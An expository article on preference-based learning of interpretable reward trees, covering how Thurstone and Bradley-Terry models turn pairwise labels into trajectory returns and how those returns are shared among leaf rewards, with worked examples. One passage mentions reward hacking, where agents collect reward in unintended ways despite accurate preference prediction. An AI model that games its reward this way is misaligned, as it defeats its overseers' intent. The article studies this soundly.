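# Learning reward trees from preferences: estimating trajectory returns and leaf rewards

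## What a reward tree is and what has to be estimated

A reward tree is a decision tree that gives a numerical reward to each step of an agent's behaviour. Each step passes through a series of yes/no tests, such as whether an aircraft is below a certain altitude, and receives the reward attached to the end point it reaches. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) introduced a way to learn such trees from people's choices between pairs of recorded behaviours. Bewley and other colleagues later revised the procedure.

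### Reward, return and trajectory

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a game or a flight simulator. At each timestep it observes the state of the environment, picks an action according to a rule, its policy, and then receives a number, the reward. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). Such a policy may accept a smaller reward now for a larger total later, as a chess player does when sacrificing a piece.

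A trajectory is one recorded run of the agent, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it. In the reward-tree papers a list of $F$ numbers, the features, describes each timestep. For an aircraft these might include altitude, roll angle and distance to another jet. If $\mathbf{x}^i_t$ is the feature list at step $t$ of trajectory $i$, $T^i$ is the number of steps and $R$ is the reward function, the return is

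$$G^i = \sum_{t=1}^{T^i} R(\mathbf{x}^i_t).$$

The sum above, which the reward-tree papers use to model people's preferences, counts every step at full weight, whereas many reinforcement learning methods give less weight to later rewards.

### Why people compare pairs

In practice, somebody has to write $R$, though textbooks usually treat it as part of the environment. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple guess at that function is likely to produce behaviour that scores well but leaves the person dissatisfied.

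Writing a reward by hand involves many arbitrary choices, even when the task is well understood. In *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) wrote one for a simulated jet that must chase another. At each step it subtracts the deviation from a distance of 20, ten times the error in the line of sight, five times the roll angle, and a further 100 whenever the altitude is below 50. Knowledge of flying doesn't determine whether the weight on the line-of-sight error should be ten or eight. Bewley et al. spent several hours on such formulas for their tasks and describe the results as a few among many equally reasonable alternatives.

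One way around the problem is to infer the reward from an expert's demonstrations, but some behaviour is hard for a person to demonstrate, such as moving a many-jointed robot that is not shaped like a human body. Another is to ask a judge for a score out of ten, but the judge has to keep a fixed scale in mind, and the scale tends to drift over a session. Comparing two recordings requires neither skill at the task nor a scale. Bewley and colleagues note that pilots know good handling when they see it but cannot always say why.

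Comparisons are also quick to make. Contractors hired by Christiano and colleagues watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and typically answered in three to five seconds. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour for which the researchers saw no obvious way to write a reward.

The drawback is that each answer carries little information. A preference label records which trajectory of a pair was better. In Bewley and Lecue's version, it also carries a strength, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the judge's estimate of the probability that the first trajectory is better. Neither form shows which moment decided the judge's preference. Christiano and colleagues kept their clips short, whereas people in the reward-tree papers compare whole trajectories, so there are more steps where the deciding moment could be.

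### Why anyone should want to read the reward

Christiano and colleagues fitted a deep neural network to the comparisons, and most later work has done the same. Such a network can represent almost any reward, but a person can learn almost nothing from reading its weights. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, object that people often have to complete a resource-intensive run of reinforcement learning before they can tell whether a learned reward matches what they wanted.

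Sometimes even that run does not reveal a fault. Kalra and Brown trained a small tree on CartPole, a simulated cart that has to balance a pole without leaving its track. The tree rewarded a nearly upright pole but had no clear test for the cart's position, because in the training recordings the pole usually fell long before the cart reached the edge. The agent still balanced the pole well from the standard starting position, so the missing test was visible in the tree but not in the agent's score.

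Accuracy on held-out comparisons cannot replace such a reading. *Preference learning in shades of gray*, a 2026 paper on interpretable reward models, reviews work on reward hacking (agents collecting reward in unintended ways) and concludes that a model can predict preferences well on familiar data and still lead an agent to behave badly.

A neural reward network can be explained after training, but the explanation is itself an approximation, and *DT-PBO*, a 2025 paper on trees learned from paired comparisons, points out that nothing guarantees it is faithful to the network. Nadaf (2026) provides some evidence for this concern in *reward-lens*, a study of two neural reward models for chatbots. Nadaf first computed how much each internal component contributed to the reward, then swapped the components' activity between a better and a worse answer to measure how much the reward changed. The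 two rankings of components had an average correlation of −0.256 in one model and −0.027 in the other, where full agreement would give 1. This shows that a plausible explanation of a reward can be wrong about what drives it, but the study tested one style of explanation on networks with eight billion parameters, so it does not show that every small reward network is beyond explaining.

The reward also matters more than most learned models because it connects the person to the agent. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, by Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), the reward explains the preferences people have expressed, prescribes what the agent should do, and causally connects the two. A reader who understands it therefore learns something about both the person and the agent. In *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malomgré and Simoens (2026) add the practical point that people could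 correct a readable reward and reuse it for other agents if it were separate from the policy.

The oldest readable option is a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The weights are easy to read, but a linear model cannot express that altitude is harmless above 50 and disastrous below it unless someone supplies that threshold as a feature. A tree can express this with one test. However, where the true reward rises smoothly as the agent gets closer to a target, a tree can only approximate the slope in steps, and smaller steps need more leaves. Bewley and colleagues call trees a "third way" between linear models and neural networks. Trees are readable only if they have few leaves, about 20 in the aircraft work, and use features that mean something to a person. Engineers helped choose 30 such features for the aircraft tasks.

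### The tree as a table of counts

Each internal node of a reward tree compares one feature with a threshold: is feature $f$ at least $c$? The answer sends the timestep down one of two branches, where it meets another test or arrives at a leaf. Because every test uses a single feature, each leaf covers a box-shaped region of feature space, and the boxes together cover the whole space without overlapping. Leaf $l$ carries one number, the leaf reward $r_l$. To find the reward of a timestep one looks up its leaf:

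$$R(\mathbf{x}) = r_{\text{leaf}(\mathbf{x})}.$$

This makes the return of a trajectory very simple to compute. All steps in the same leaf earn the same amount, so they can be grouped. Let $n_{il}$ be the number of timesteps that trajectory $i$ spends in leaf $l$. The predicted return, the total that the tree pays for the trajectory, is then

$$\hat{G}^i = \sum_{t=1}^{T^i} r_{\text{leaf}(\mathbf{x}^i_t)} = \sum_{l} n_{il}\, r_l .$$

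A trajectory's return can be calculated from the number of its steps that fall in each leaf and the leaf rewards. The order of the steps doesn't affect the return, and neither do differences between steps in the same leaf.

The calculations below use a small example in which an agent has to reach a goal. The only feature is the agent's distance to the goal. The three trajectories, A, B and C, are each four steps long. The tree has one test, which checks whether the distance is below 5, and two leaves, "near" and "far".

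| Trajectory | Distance at each step | Steps near | Steps far | Predicted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 4, 2, 1 | 3 | 1 | $3r_{\text{near}} + r_{\text{far}}$ |
| B | 9, 6, 4, 3 | 2 | 2 | $2r_{\text{near}} + 2r_{\text{far}}$ |
| C | 9, 8, 8, 7 | 0 | 4 | $4r_{\text{far}}$ |

A judge compares three trajectories and prefers A to B, A to C, and B to C. In the preference graph, each trajectory is a point, and each preference label is an arrow from the worse trajectory to the better one.

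With a near reward of 1 and a far reward of 0, the predicted returns of A, B and C are 3, 2 and 0, which agree with all three labels. The gap in return is $r_{\text{near}} - r_{\text{far}}$ between A and B, twice that between B and C, and three times that between A and C. Any near reward larger than the far reward therefore reproduces the judge's order, so the directions of the labels determine which leaf has the higher reward but not by how much. Adding the same constant to both leaf rewards leaves these gaps unchanged, because every trajectory has four steps and its return changes by four times the constant.

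The sum rests on the assumption that a judge values each step separately and gives every step equal weight. Bewley and Lecue say they adopt this assumption because it is mathematically convenient, not because psychology supports it. According to the peak-end rule, people who watch a video give extra weight to its most intense moments and its ending. They may also judge what nearly happened or what they expect to happen next, neither of which appears in the counts. In their experiments with people, Bewley and Lecue showed the two videos side by side, looped them and set no time limit. They hoped this would weaken the peak-end effect, but it doesn't address judgements about things that are not in the recording.

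### What makes the estimation hard

In the example, the tree was given and only two leaf rewards were missing. A real learner starts with only the trajectories and the labels, so it has to find the tests as well as the rewards, which is difficult for two reasons.

One difficulty is that the judge compares whole trajectories, preferring A to C, while the tree has to assign a reward to each step. A's first step, at distance 8, looks just like two of C's steps, yet it belongs to the best of the three trajectories. It may have been a clever opening move that deserves credit, or the judge may have ignored it. The labels don't distinguish these cases, so any method has to assume something about how credit spreads over time.

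The tests are the other obstacle. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how the error would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves all the parameters in the direction that lowers the error. This doesn't work for a threshold, because as the threshold moves, the error is flat almost everywhere and jumps at isolated points. If the threshold in the example rises from 5 to 5.5, no step changes sides, so the counts, the predicted returns and the error stay the same. If it rises past 6, one of B's steps moves from far to near. B then has the same counts as A, so the tree predicts the same return for both, whatever the leaf rewards are. Bewley and colleagues conclude that fitting tests and rewards together, directly to the labels, is computationally intractable.

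A computer cannot try every tree because there are too many. In the aircraft experiments, 200 trajectories of 20 steps give 4,000 timesteps. If each feature has a different value at every timestep, each of the 30 features can be split in 3,999 places. That gives about 120,000 candidates for the first test and billions of possible pairs of tests.

Gradient descent does work on trees whose tests are soft, so that a step goes partly left and partly right. Such trees usually combine many features in each test, which, as Bewley and colleagues note, makes them far harder to read. To keep hard tests on single features, Bewley and his co-authors break the problem into four stages, each with a simpler aim of its own:

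1. Return estimation treats every trajectory as a single item and turns the labels into one number for each, the return estimate $g^i$, which is higher for trajectories that judges tend to prefer.
2. Leaf reward estimation shares each return estimate among the steps of its trajectory and averages the shares that fall in a leaf to obtain $r_l$.
3. Growth starts from a single leaf and adds one test at a time, each time taking the split that most improves a measure of fit.
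4. Pruning removes tests again and keeps the version of the tree that best balances errors on the labels against the number of leaves.

Bewley and Lecue first used "fitness" for the return of a trajectory and "reward components" for the rewards of leaves, but the papers of 2022 and 2023 use the newer terms. In all the papers, the return estimate $g^i$ comes from the labels before any tree exists, while the predicted return $\hat{G}^i$ comes from the finished tree. In the example, $g$ can take three unrelated values for A, B and C, but the tree has only two leaf rewards to match them.

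The second and third stages alternate because evaluating a candidate split requires leaf rewards for the two new leaves. The tree is also grown greedily, meaning that the best next test is chosen without considering later tests. Dividing the problem into stages makes it solvable but removes any guarantee that the final tree fits the labels best, and an error in the return estimates affects everything computed from them.

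## Turning preferences into a return for each trajectory

The first stage computes the return estimates $g^i$ from the preference labels alone. Psychologists and statisticians call this problem paired comparisons, and the reward-tree papers use two of their models. Bewley and Lecue used a model from 1927 and solved it with matrix algebra, while the later papers fit a model from 1952 by gradient descent.

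### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone assumed that an item makes a slightly different impression each time a person looks at it, and that these impressions follow a normal curve around a typical value. A person comparing two items prefers the one whose impression is higher at that moment, so the item with the lower typical value sometimes wins. The share of wins shows how far apart the typical values are. They are equal if each item wins half the time, and far apart if one wins 90% of the time.

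Let $\mu_i$ be the typical value of item $i$, and let $s_{ij}$ be the standard deviation of the difference between the impressions of $i$ and $j$. Then

$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{s_{ij}}\right),$$

where $i \succ j$ means that the person prefers $i$ to $j$, and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. Applying the inverse function $\Phi^{-1}$ to both sides turns a known probability into a distance between two values.

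The obstacle is $s_{ij}$, which can differ from pair to pair, so Thurstone worked out simplified cases. His *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* compared Case III, in which some items vary more than others, with Case V, in which all items have the same spread. Case V also assumes that the impressions of different items are uncorrelated. Every $s_{ij}$ is then equal, so we can use it as the unit of measurement, and the law becomes $\mu_i - \mu_j = \Phi^{-1}(P)$.

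Mosteller's *Remarks on the Method of Paired Comparisons* (1951) showed that the usual Case V calculation is a least-squares estimate, which minimises the sum of squared differences between the gaps in the solution and the gaps that the choices imply. It also showed that the same calculation works if all pairs of items are equally correlated. Harold Gulliksen's *A least squares solution for paired comparisons with incomplete data* (1956) covered the case where people have compared only some of the pairs, which is normal in reward learning. In the aircraft experiments, the oracle labelled 1,000 of the 19,900 possible pairs of 200 trajectories, about 5%.

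Psychologists could obtain $P$ by counting repeated choices. Bewley and Lecue ask about each pair at most once, so they use the strength of the label instead. In their survey, people rated each pair from 0 to 10. Bewley and Lecue converted the ratings to probabilities in equal steps, from 0.9 for the strongest preference for the first trajectory, through 0.5 for indifference, to 0.1 for the strongest preference for the second. This treats a person's stated confidence as a frequency over many judgements. Their oracle gave 0.9 to the trajectory with the higher true return, however small the difference, and 0.5 to ties.

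### The least-squares solution

Suppose label $k$ compares trajectories $i$ and $j$ and has strength $y_k$, the probability that $i$ is better. Under Case V, this label implies a gap of $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(y_k)$ between their values. A label of 0.9 implies a gap of 1.28, a label of 0.5 implies no gap, and a label of 0.1 implies a gap of −1.28. The return estimates minimise

$$\sum_k \left(g^{i} - g^{j} - z_k\right)^2.$$

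The same sum can be written with a matrix $D$ that has one row per label and one column per trajectory. The row for label $k$ contains 1 in column $i$, −1 in column $j$ and 0 elsewhere, so that $D\mathbf{g}$ is the list of gaps. Setting the derivatives of the sum to zero gives

$$D^\top D\,\mathbf{g} = D^\top \mathbf{z}.$$

The matrix $D^\top D$ is the Laplacian of the graph. Its diagonal entry for trajectory $i$ is the number of labels that involve $i$, and its entry for $i$ and $j$ is minus the number of labels that compare the two. The matrix depends on which pairs the judge saw but not on the answers, which appear only on the right-hand side.

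Row $i$ of the equation says that $g^i$ is an average over the comparisons in which $i$ took part:

$$g^i = \frac{1}{d_i}\sum_{j} \left(g^j + z_{ij}\right),$$

where $d_i$ is the number of those comparisons and $z_{ij}$ is the gap by which $i$ beat $j$, negative if $i$ lost. A win against a highly rated trajectory therefore raises the estimate more than a win against a poor one.

In the example with trajectories A, B and C, the judge preferred A to B, A to C, and B to C. If all three labels have strength 0.9, the equation is

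$$\begin{pmatrix}2&-1&-1\\-1&2&-1\\-1&-1&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}g^A\\g^B\\g^C\end{pmatrix}=1.28\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\\-2\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the three estimates add up to zero, the left-hand side is $3\mathbf{g}$, and the solution is about 0.85, 0 and −0.85. Each label implies a gap of 1.28, but three points on a line cannot all be 1.28 apart. Least squares spreads the misfit evenly across the labels, so the solution fits none of them exactly. A is 0.85 above B and 1.71 above C, so under the model A would beat B 80% of the time and C 96% of the time.

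Bewley and Lecue use Case V only for this stage and describe the resulting estimates as somewhat biased. Their full model lets the spread differ between pairs, depending on how uncertain the leaf rewards are, but those uncertainties don't exist until there is a tree.

### Why the labels stop at 0.1 and 0.9

A judge who is certain would give a label of 1, but $\Phi^{-1}(1)$ is infinite, and one infinite entry in $\mathbf{z}$ makes the whole solution unusable. Bewley and Lecue therefore keep every label between $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. They chose this value to match the 10% random error rate that Christiano and colleagues assumed.

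The value of $\varepsilon$ does not affect the relative positions of the trajectories with their oracle. The oracle gives only three answers, so changing $\varepsilon$ multiplies every nonzero gap by the same factor. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the estimates for A, B and C would be 1.55, 0 and −1.55, in the same proportions as before.

With people's ratings, however, $\varepsilon$ affects how much a strong rating counts. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the strongest rating implies a gap of 1.28 and the next strongest, at 0.82, implies a gap of 0.92, so the strongest counts 1.4 times as much. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.01, it would count 1.9 times as much, and the ratings give no way to tell which ratio is right.

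A more serious problem is that the limit sets a target for every gap, including gaps that should be large. In the example, the labels for A over B and B over C alone would put A 2.56 above C. Adding the label for A over C reduces this gap to 1.71, even though the new label is consistent with the other two, because least squares penalises a gap for being larger than 1.28 just as it does for being smaller.

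This can lead the method to misorder trajectories even when every label is correct. Suppose there are eight trajectories: a best one, a second best, three middling ones and three poor ones. The judge compares the best with the second best and with the three poor ones, the second best with the three middling ones, and each middling one with each poor one. Every label is correct and has strength 0.9. The least-squares estimate puts the second-best trajectory 1.92 above the poor ones and the best only 1.76 above them, although the judge preferred the best when comparing the two. This happens because each of the best trajectory's three comparisons with poor trajectories pulls its estimate towards 1.28 above them, while the second best was preferred over stronger trajectories.

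### Connected comparisons and a missing zero point

Suppose the judge also compares two new trajectories, D and E, but only with each other. The labels then don't show how D and E rank against A, B and C, and adding the same amount to the estimated returns of D and E leaves the fit unchanged. We can compare all the estimates only if the graph is connected, meaning that a path of labels links any two trajectories, whichever way the arrows point. Bewley and Lecue cite László Csató's 2015 work on least-squares ranking for this condition. They guarantee it by requiring every pair after the first to include at least one trajectory that already has a label.

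In the later papers, Bewley and colleagues ensure the same thing as they collect trajectories, by immediately comparing each new run of the agent with a random selection of earlier runs. With 1,000 labels for 200 trajectories, they compare a new run with about five earlier ones, and the average trajectory appears in ten comparisons.

Even a connected graph leaves one number undetermined. Each row of the Laplacian adds up to zero, so adding the same constant to every estimate changes nothing in the equations. Bewley and Lecue write their solution as

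$$\tilde{\boldsymbol\mu} = (D^\top D)^{-1} D^\top \mathbf{z},$$

but the inverse in this formula doesn't exist, because a matrix that sends a nonzero list of numbers to zero has no inverse. A program has to set one estimate to a chosen value and solve for the others, or use a pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse that also works for such matrices. For a connected graph, the pseudo-inverse picks the solution whose estimates add up to zero, as in the example above. The choice has no effect on preferences between trajectories of equal length, and all of Bewley and Lecue's trajectories within a task were equally long.

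Return estimates from a connected graph are comparable but can still be unreliable. Least squares can use one label to correct another only if the two lie on a loop in the graph, as the three labels between A, B and C do. Without loops, it reproduces every label exactly, including the mistaken ones. The number of independent loops in a connected graph is the number of labels minus the number of labelled trajectories, plus one. The aircraft experiments have 801 such loops. Bewley and Lecue's offline driving task, with 1,000 recorded trajectories and about 600 labels, had far fewer opportunities for correction. A connected set of 600 labels can reach at most 601 trajectories, so at least about 400 had no return estimate based on labels. If the labels did reach 601, the graph would have no loops.

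### The Bradley-Terry likelihood

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the other model in 1952. Each item has a positive strength $p_i$, and the probability that $i$ beats $j$ is its share of their combined strength:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j} = \frac{1}{1+\exp(g^j - g^i)}, \qquad g^i = \log p_i .$$

In the second form, the probability depends on the difference between two values, as in Thurstone's model, but with a logistic curve instead of a normal one. If the standard normal curve is stretched horizontally by a factor of about 1.7, the two never differ by more than one percentage point.

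Bewley and colleagues switched to this model in *Reward Learning with Trees*, where a label has a direction but no strength. They look for the estimates that make the observed labels most probable. This is the same as minimising the negative log-likelihood,

$$\ell(\mathbf{g}) = \sum_{(i,j)} \log\!\left(1 + \exp(g^i - g^j)\right),$$

where each pair $(i,j)$ stands for a label that prefers $j$ to $i$. A label costs little if the preferred trajectory is far ahead and a great deal if it is far behind. Unlike the squared error of Case V, the cost never increases when a correct gap gets wider.

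The derivative of $\ell$ with respect to a trajectory's estimate is the number of wins the model predicts for it minus its actual number of wins. If a trajectory won more often than predicted, gradient descent raises its estimate. At a minimum of $\ell$, predicted and actual wins are equal for every trajectory.

Bewley and colleagues use Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each number, with a learning rate of 0.1. They stop when the average loss per label changes by less than 0.00001 between steps.

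### When no best estimate exists

In the main aircraft experiments, the oracle always prefers the trajectory with the higher true return. With these labels, the loss that Adam is used to minimise has no minimum.

Suppose the estimates for A, B and C in the example are $x$, 0 and $-x$. The average loss per label is 0.25 for $x=1$, 0.033 for $x=3$, 0.0045 for $x=5$ and 0.00003 for $x=10$. Increasing $x$ always makes the observed labels more probable, so the loss approaches zero but never reaches it.

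The same thing happens whenever the trajectories can be divided into two groups so that no trajectory in the second is preferred to one in the first. Raising every return in the first group by the same amount leaves the gaps within each group unchanged and lowers the loss on every label between the groups. A finite solution therefore requires a directed path from every trajectory to every other. Least squares needs only a connected graph because each label implies a finite gap under that method.

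Real judges make mistakes, but a few mistakes don't always make the solution finite. A single undefeated trajectory prevents a finite solution, and if each label had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, a trajectory better than all its opponents would still win all of ten comparisons 35% of the time.

If the judge in the example also gives one contrary label, preferring C to A, then A and C have each beaten the other once, and the arrows form a loop through all three trajectories. With estimates of $x$, 0 and $-x$ for A, B and C, A's predicted number of wins is the probability of beating B plus twice the probability of beating C. Setting this equal to A's two actual wins gives $x \approx 0.42$. The predicted probability that A beats C is then 70%, though it would have approached 100% without the contrary label. The table compares this with Case V, in which every label has strength 0.9.

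| Labels | Case V estimates for A, B, C | Bradley-Terry estimates for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| A over B, A over C, B over C | 0.85, 0, −0.85 | No finite solution |
| The same, plus C over A | 0.26, 0, −0.26 | 0.42, 0, −0.42 |

Neither procedure repeats a pair, so the labels in the reward-tree experiments can contradict each other only through loops of three or more trajectories, such as A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. If these are the only three labels, both methods give all three trajectories the same estimated return.

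When there is no finite solution, the stopping rule determines how far apart the estimates are. Bewley and colleagues then rescale the estimates so that their standard deviation equals the average number of steps in a trajectory, and shift them so that they all have the same sign. In the example, where trajectories have four steps, the rescaled estimates are 9.8, 4.9 and 0, with or without the contrary label and regardless of the value of $x$ when the descent stopped.

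Rescaling removes both the overall spread and the information about how well the labels agreed with each other. A judge who contradicted an earlier answer and one who was consistent can produce identical return estimates. This is harmless when growing and pruning trees by the 0-1 loss, because multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change the direction of any predicted preference.

The example is unusually symmetrical, however. In a larger graph the gaps grow at different speeds, so the relative distances between trajectories depend on when the descent stops and which optimiser is used. If four trajectories start from zero and the labels rank them consistently in all six pairs, Adam's first step raises the top two equally and lowers the bottom two equally. Ordinary gradient descent would raise the top trajectory three times as much as the second. Adam's later steps separate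 the tied trajectories, but the final distances still partly reflect the path taken.

*Reward Learning with Trees* includes the standard deviation as a constraint on the minimisation. The constrained problem has a finite solution even when the labels contain no errors, because the gaps cannot all grow indefinitely. But Bewley and colleagues run Adam without the constraint and rescale afterwards, which generally gives a different answer. The 2023 aircraft paper drops the constraint from the formula and describes the rescaling as a detail that, in the researchers' informal impression, makes the tree easier to interpret.

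### Why the papers changed models

Bewley and Lecue tried Bradley-Terry before settling on Case V, but dropped it for two reasons. First, most trajectories received estimates very close to zero, while a few received estimates several orders of magnitude larger. When they averaged these estimates to obtain leaf rewards, the few large ones obscured every other difference. Second, a single wrong label often changed the ranking of the trajectories dramatically, which they considered too risky for work with people. Case V gave a roughly normal spread of estimates and was less sensitive to mistakes.

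A year later, Bewley and colleagues returned to the Bradley-Terry model for consistency with earlier research, most of which uses it. They remarked in passing that the change "makes little difference to the result". In the aircraft paper, they added that it avoids the "awkward clipping step", which they said was there to make matrix inversion possible. But clipping doesn't affect whether the matrix can be inverted, because the Laplacian doesn't contain the strengths of the labels and is equally singular with and without clipping. As Bewley and Lecue had explained, clipping prevents an infinite value on the other side of the equation.

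The two verdicts on Bradley-Terry are easier to reconcile if the first concerned the strengths $p_i$ and not their logarithms $g^i$. Bewley and Lecue computed their estimates with two algorithms. One, minorisation-maximisation, repeatedly updates the strengths without ever lowering the likelihood. The other, by Negahban and colleagues, estimates each trajectory's strength from the time that a random walk from losers to winners spends there. Both produce positive strengths in their standard forms. Bewley and Lecue do not mention converting these to logarithms, so what follows is an inference.

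Strengths would have the skew that they describe. Suppose eleven trajectories have values $g$ spaced evenly from −5 to 5. Their strengths range from 0.007 to 148, and the top trajectory alone holds 63% of the total. Taking logarithms preserves the ranking of trajectories but changes how leaves compare when their trajectories are averaged. A leaf visited by the top trajectory and several poor ones would have an excellent average strength but a mediocre average logarithm. Only the logarithms suit the reward-tree model, in which the probability of a preference depends on a difference between returns, and returns are sums of rewards.

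Bewley and Lecue support this reading when they write that the two models often behave similarly in practice. That is hard to reconcile with a difference of several orders of magnitude unless the numbers were on different scales. Divergence could also have caused large outliers. If the researchers gave the algorithms only the direction of each label, undefeated trajectories would have had no finite estimate, and the result would have depended on when the algorithm stopped. Both different scales and divergence may have been present.

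The random-walk algorithm may partly explain the complaint about single mistakes. Taking logarithms can't explain it, because logarithms leave the ranking unchanged. In one example, four trajectories have a known order and every pair is compared once, and the only mistake is that the last beats the first. Least squares and the Bradley-Terry likelihood both give a tie between the first two and a tie between the last two. The random walk gives the four trajectories 40%, 30%, 10% and 20% of the walker's time, in order. The last trajectory ranks above the third, despite losing to it, because the mistaken label lets the walker move directly from the first trajectory, which it visits most, to the last.

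The missing maximum could also make rankings unstable. If one group of trajectories never loses to another, maximizing the likelihood moves their estimates apart without limit, so every member of the first group ranks above every member of the second. A single mistaken label can end this separation and change how members of the two groups rank against each other. The least-squares solution is linear in the labels, so for a given set of comparisons, reversing one label can change each estimate only by a limited amount.

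The later procedure avoids some of these difficulties by working with $g$ directly and stopping after a finite number of steps. The main aircraft experiments also had error-free labels and more loops per trajectory than the driving task. The remark that the choice of model makes little difference is therefore credible for those experiments, but it doesn't show that the two methods would agree on a few hundred labels from people. In the eight-trajectory example, they disagree even though every label is right. Least squares misorders the top two trajectories, while minimising the Bradley-Terry loss far enough puts every labelled pair in the correct order.

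### Sparse comparisons

Both methods fit a separate free parameter for each trajectory's return. They ignore what happens in the trajectory, so two identical trajectories can receive different estimates if they were compared with different alternatives or if the judge made a mistake about one of them. With only a few comparisons per trajectory, such differences are common.

Bewley and colleagues also trained a neural reward model on the aircraft tasks for comparison. It used the same Bradley-Terry likelihood, but the value of a trajectory was the sum of the network's rewards for its steps. The network had three layers of 256 units, and each update consisted of 100 gradient steps on batches of 32 labels. Since the features determine the rewards, trajectories with identical features have equal returns, and a label about one trajectory also affects the predictions for similar ones. The network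 can therefore learn from comparisons that would be too sparse to rank each trajectory separately. Its rewards stay finite only if some labels contradict each other or training is limited. Bewley and colleagues rescaled the network's outputs after training, as they did with the return estimates for trees.

Bewley and Lecue also tried fitting leaf rewards directly to the labels, without separate return estimates, using TrueSkill, a rating system for video-game players. This was too slow for growing a tree, so the reward-tree procedure shares information between similar trajectories only when it averages their return estimates within the leaves.

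## Sharing a trajectory's return among the leaves

The return estimates give one number per trajectory, but a reward tree needs one per leaf. In the running example, the Case V estimates for A, B and C are 0.854, 0 and −0.854, and the tree needs rewards for two leaves, near and far. Bewley and Lecue tried several ways of setting the leaf rewards and kept the simplest. The later papers changed it only to allow trajectories of different lengths.

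### Equal credit

Under the rule they kept, every timestep of trajectory $i$ receives the same share of its return estimate, $g^i/T^i$. The leaf reward is the average share over all the timesteps in the leaf:

$$r_l = \frac{\sum_i n_{il}\; g^i/T^i}{\sum_i n_{il}},$$

where $n_{il}$ is again the number of steps that trajectory $i$ spends in leaf $l$. In the 2021 version the sums cover only trajectories with at least one preference label, since the others have no return estimate.

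| Trajectory | Return estimate | Share per step | Steps near | Steps far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.854 | 0.214 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| C | −0.854 | −0.214 | 0 | 4 |

The near leaf holds three steps from A and two from B, so its reward is 3 × 0.214 / 5 = 0.128. The far leaf holds one step from A, two from B and four from C, which gives a reward of (0.214 − 4 × 0.214) / 7 = −0.092.

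Bewley and Lecue argue that dividing a trajectory's return evenly among its timesteps is the weakest assumption available, because nobody can know in advance which timesteps produced it. The assumption can't be literally true, since the tree later assigns different rewards to different steps of the same trajectory. Equal credit is better understood as a starting point that the averaging then corrects. A's first step, at distance 8, starts with a share of 0.214 because it belongs to the best trajectory, but its final reward is −0.092 because most of the steps that resemble it belong to C.

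The correction works only if the data are varied enough. A kind of step that occurs equally often in good and bad trajectories ends up with an average reward, as it should if it makes no difference, but one that occurs mostly in good trajectories keeps a high reward even if it contributed nothing.

### An ordinary regression tree

Equal credit turns the problem into one that standard software can solve. Imagine a table with one row for each timestep, containing its features and, as the number to predict, the share $g^i/T^i$ of the trajectory it came from. In the example the table has twelve rows: four with the target 0.214, four with 0 and four with −0.214. A regression tree is a decision tree that predicts a number, and its usual aim is to minimise the squared error

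$$\sum_i n_{il}\left(\frac{g^i}{T^i} - r_l\right)^2$$

summed over its leaves. The value of $r_l$ that minimises this expression is the mean of the targets in the leaf, which is exactly the formula above.

The same procedure can choose the tests. In the example, a tree with a single leaf has a total squared error of 0.365. Splitting at a distance of 5 reduces this to 0.224, and no other threshold on distance does better, so the algorithm would have found the example's test by itself. Bewley and Lecue could use an existing, fast implementation of regression trees with almost no changes.

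The calculation is fast because each leaf's reward is independent of the others. When a new test splits a leaf, only the two new leaves need new rewards. To compare thresholds on one feature, a program can sort the steps by that feature, move them across the boundary one at a time and update two running totals.

Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, add that a reader can trace each reward back to a return estimate and a step count for every trajectory. In their illustration, one leaf's reward is an average over four steps from one trajectory, two from another and three from a third. Neither joint least squares nor a neural network gives such a simple account of where a reward came from.

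However, the table of timesteps overstates the amount of data. In the aircraft experiments it has up to 5,000 rows but at most 200 distinct targets, one per trajectory. If a leaf contains twenty steps from a single trajectory, its reward rests on one return estimate, but a regression tree that treats the rows as independent counts that estimate as twenty observations.

### Why equal credit shrinks the gaps

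With leaf rewards of 0.128 and −0.092, the predicted returns of A, B and C are 0.293, 0.073 and −0.366. They are in the right order, but the gap between A and C is only 0.66, compared with 1.71 in the return estimates.

This shrinkage follows from the formula. Suppose every trajectory has the same length $T$, and let $N_l = \sum_j n_{jl}$ be the total number of steps in leaf $l$. Putting the leaf rewards into the sum for the predicted return gives

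$$\hat G^i = \sum_l n_{il}\, r_l = \sum_j w_{ij}\, g^j, \qquad w_{ij} = \sum_l \frac{n_{il}}{T}\cdot\frac{n_{jl}}{N_l}.$$

The weights $w_{ij}$ are nonnegative, and for a given $i$ they add up to 1. This is because the fractions $n_{jl}/N_l$ add up to 1 over all trajectories in each leaf, as do the fractions $n_{il}/T$ over the leaves. Each predicted return is therefore a weighted average of the return estimates and lies between the lowest and highest estimates.

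Suppose we pick a random step of trajectory $i$, then a random step from all the steps in the same leaf. The weight $w_{ij}$ is the probability that the second step belongs to trajectory $j$. Trajectory A's weights are 0.486 for itself, 0.371 for B and 0.143 for C, so its predicted return is 0.854 × (0.486 − 0.143) = 0.293.

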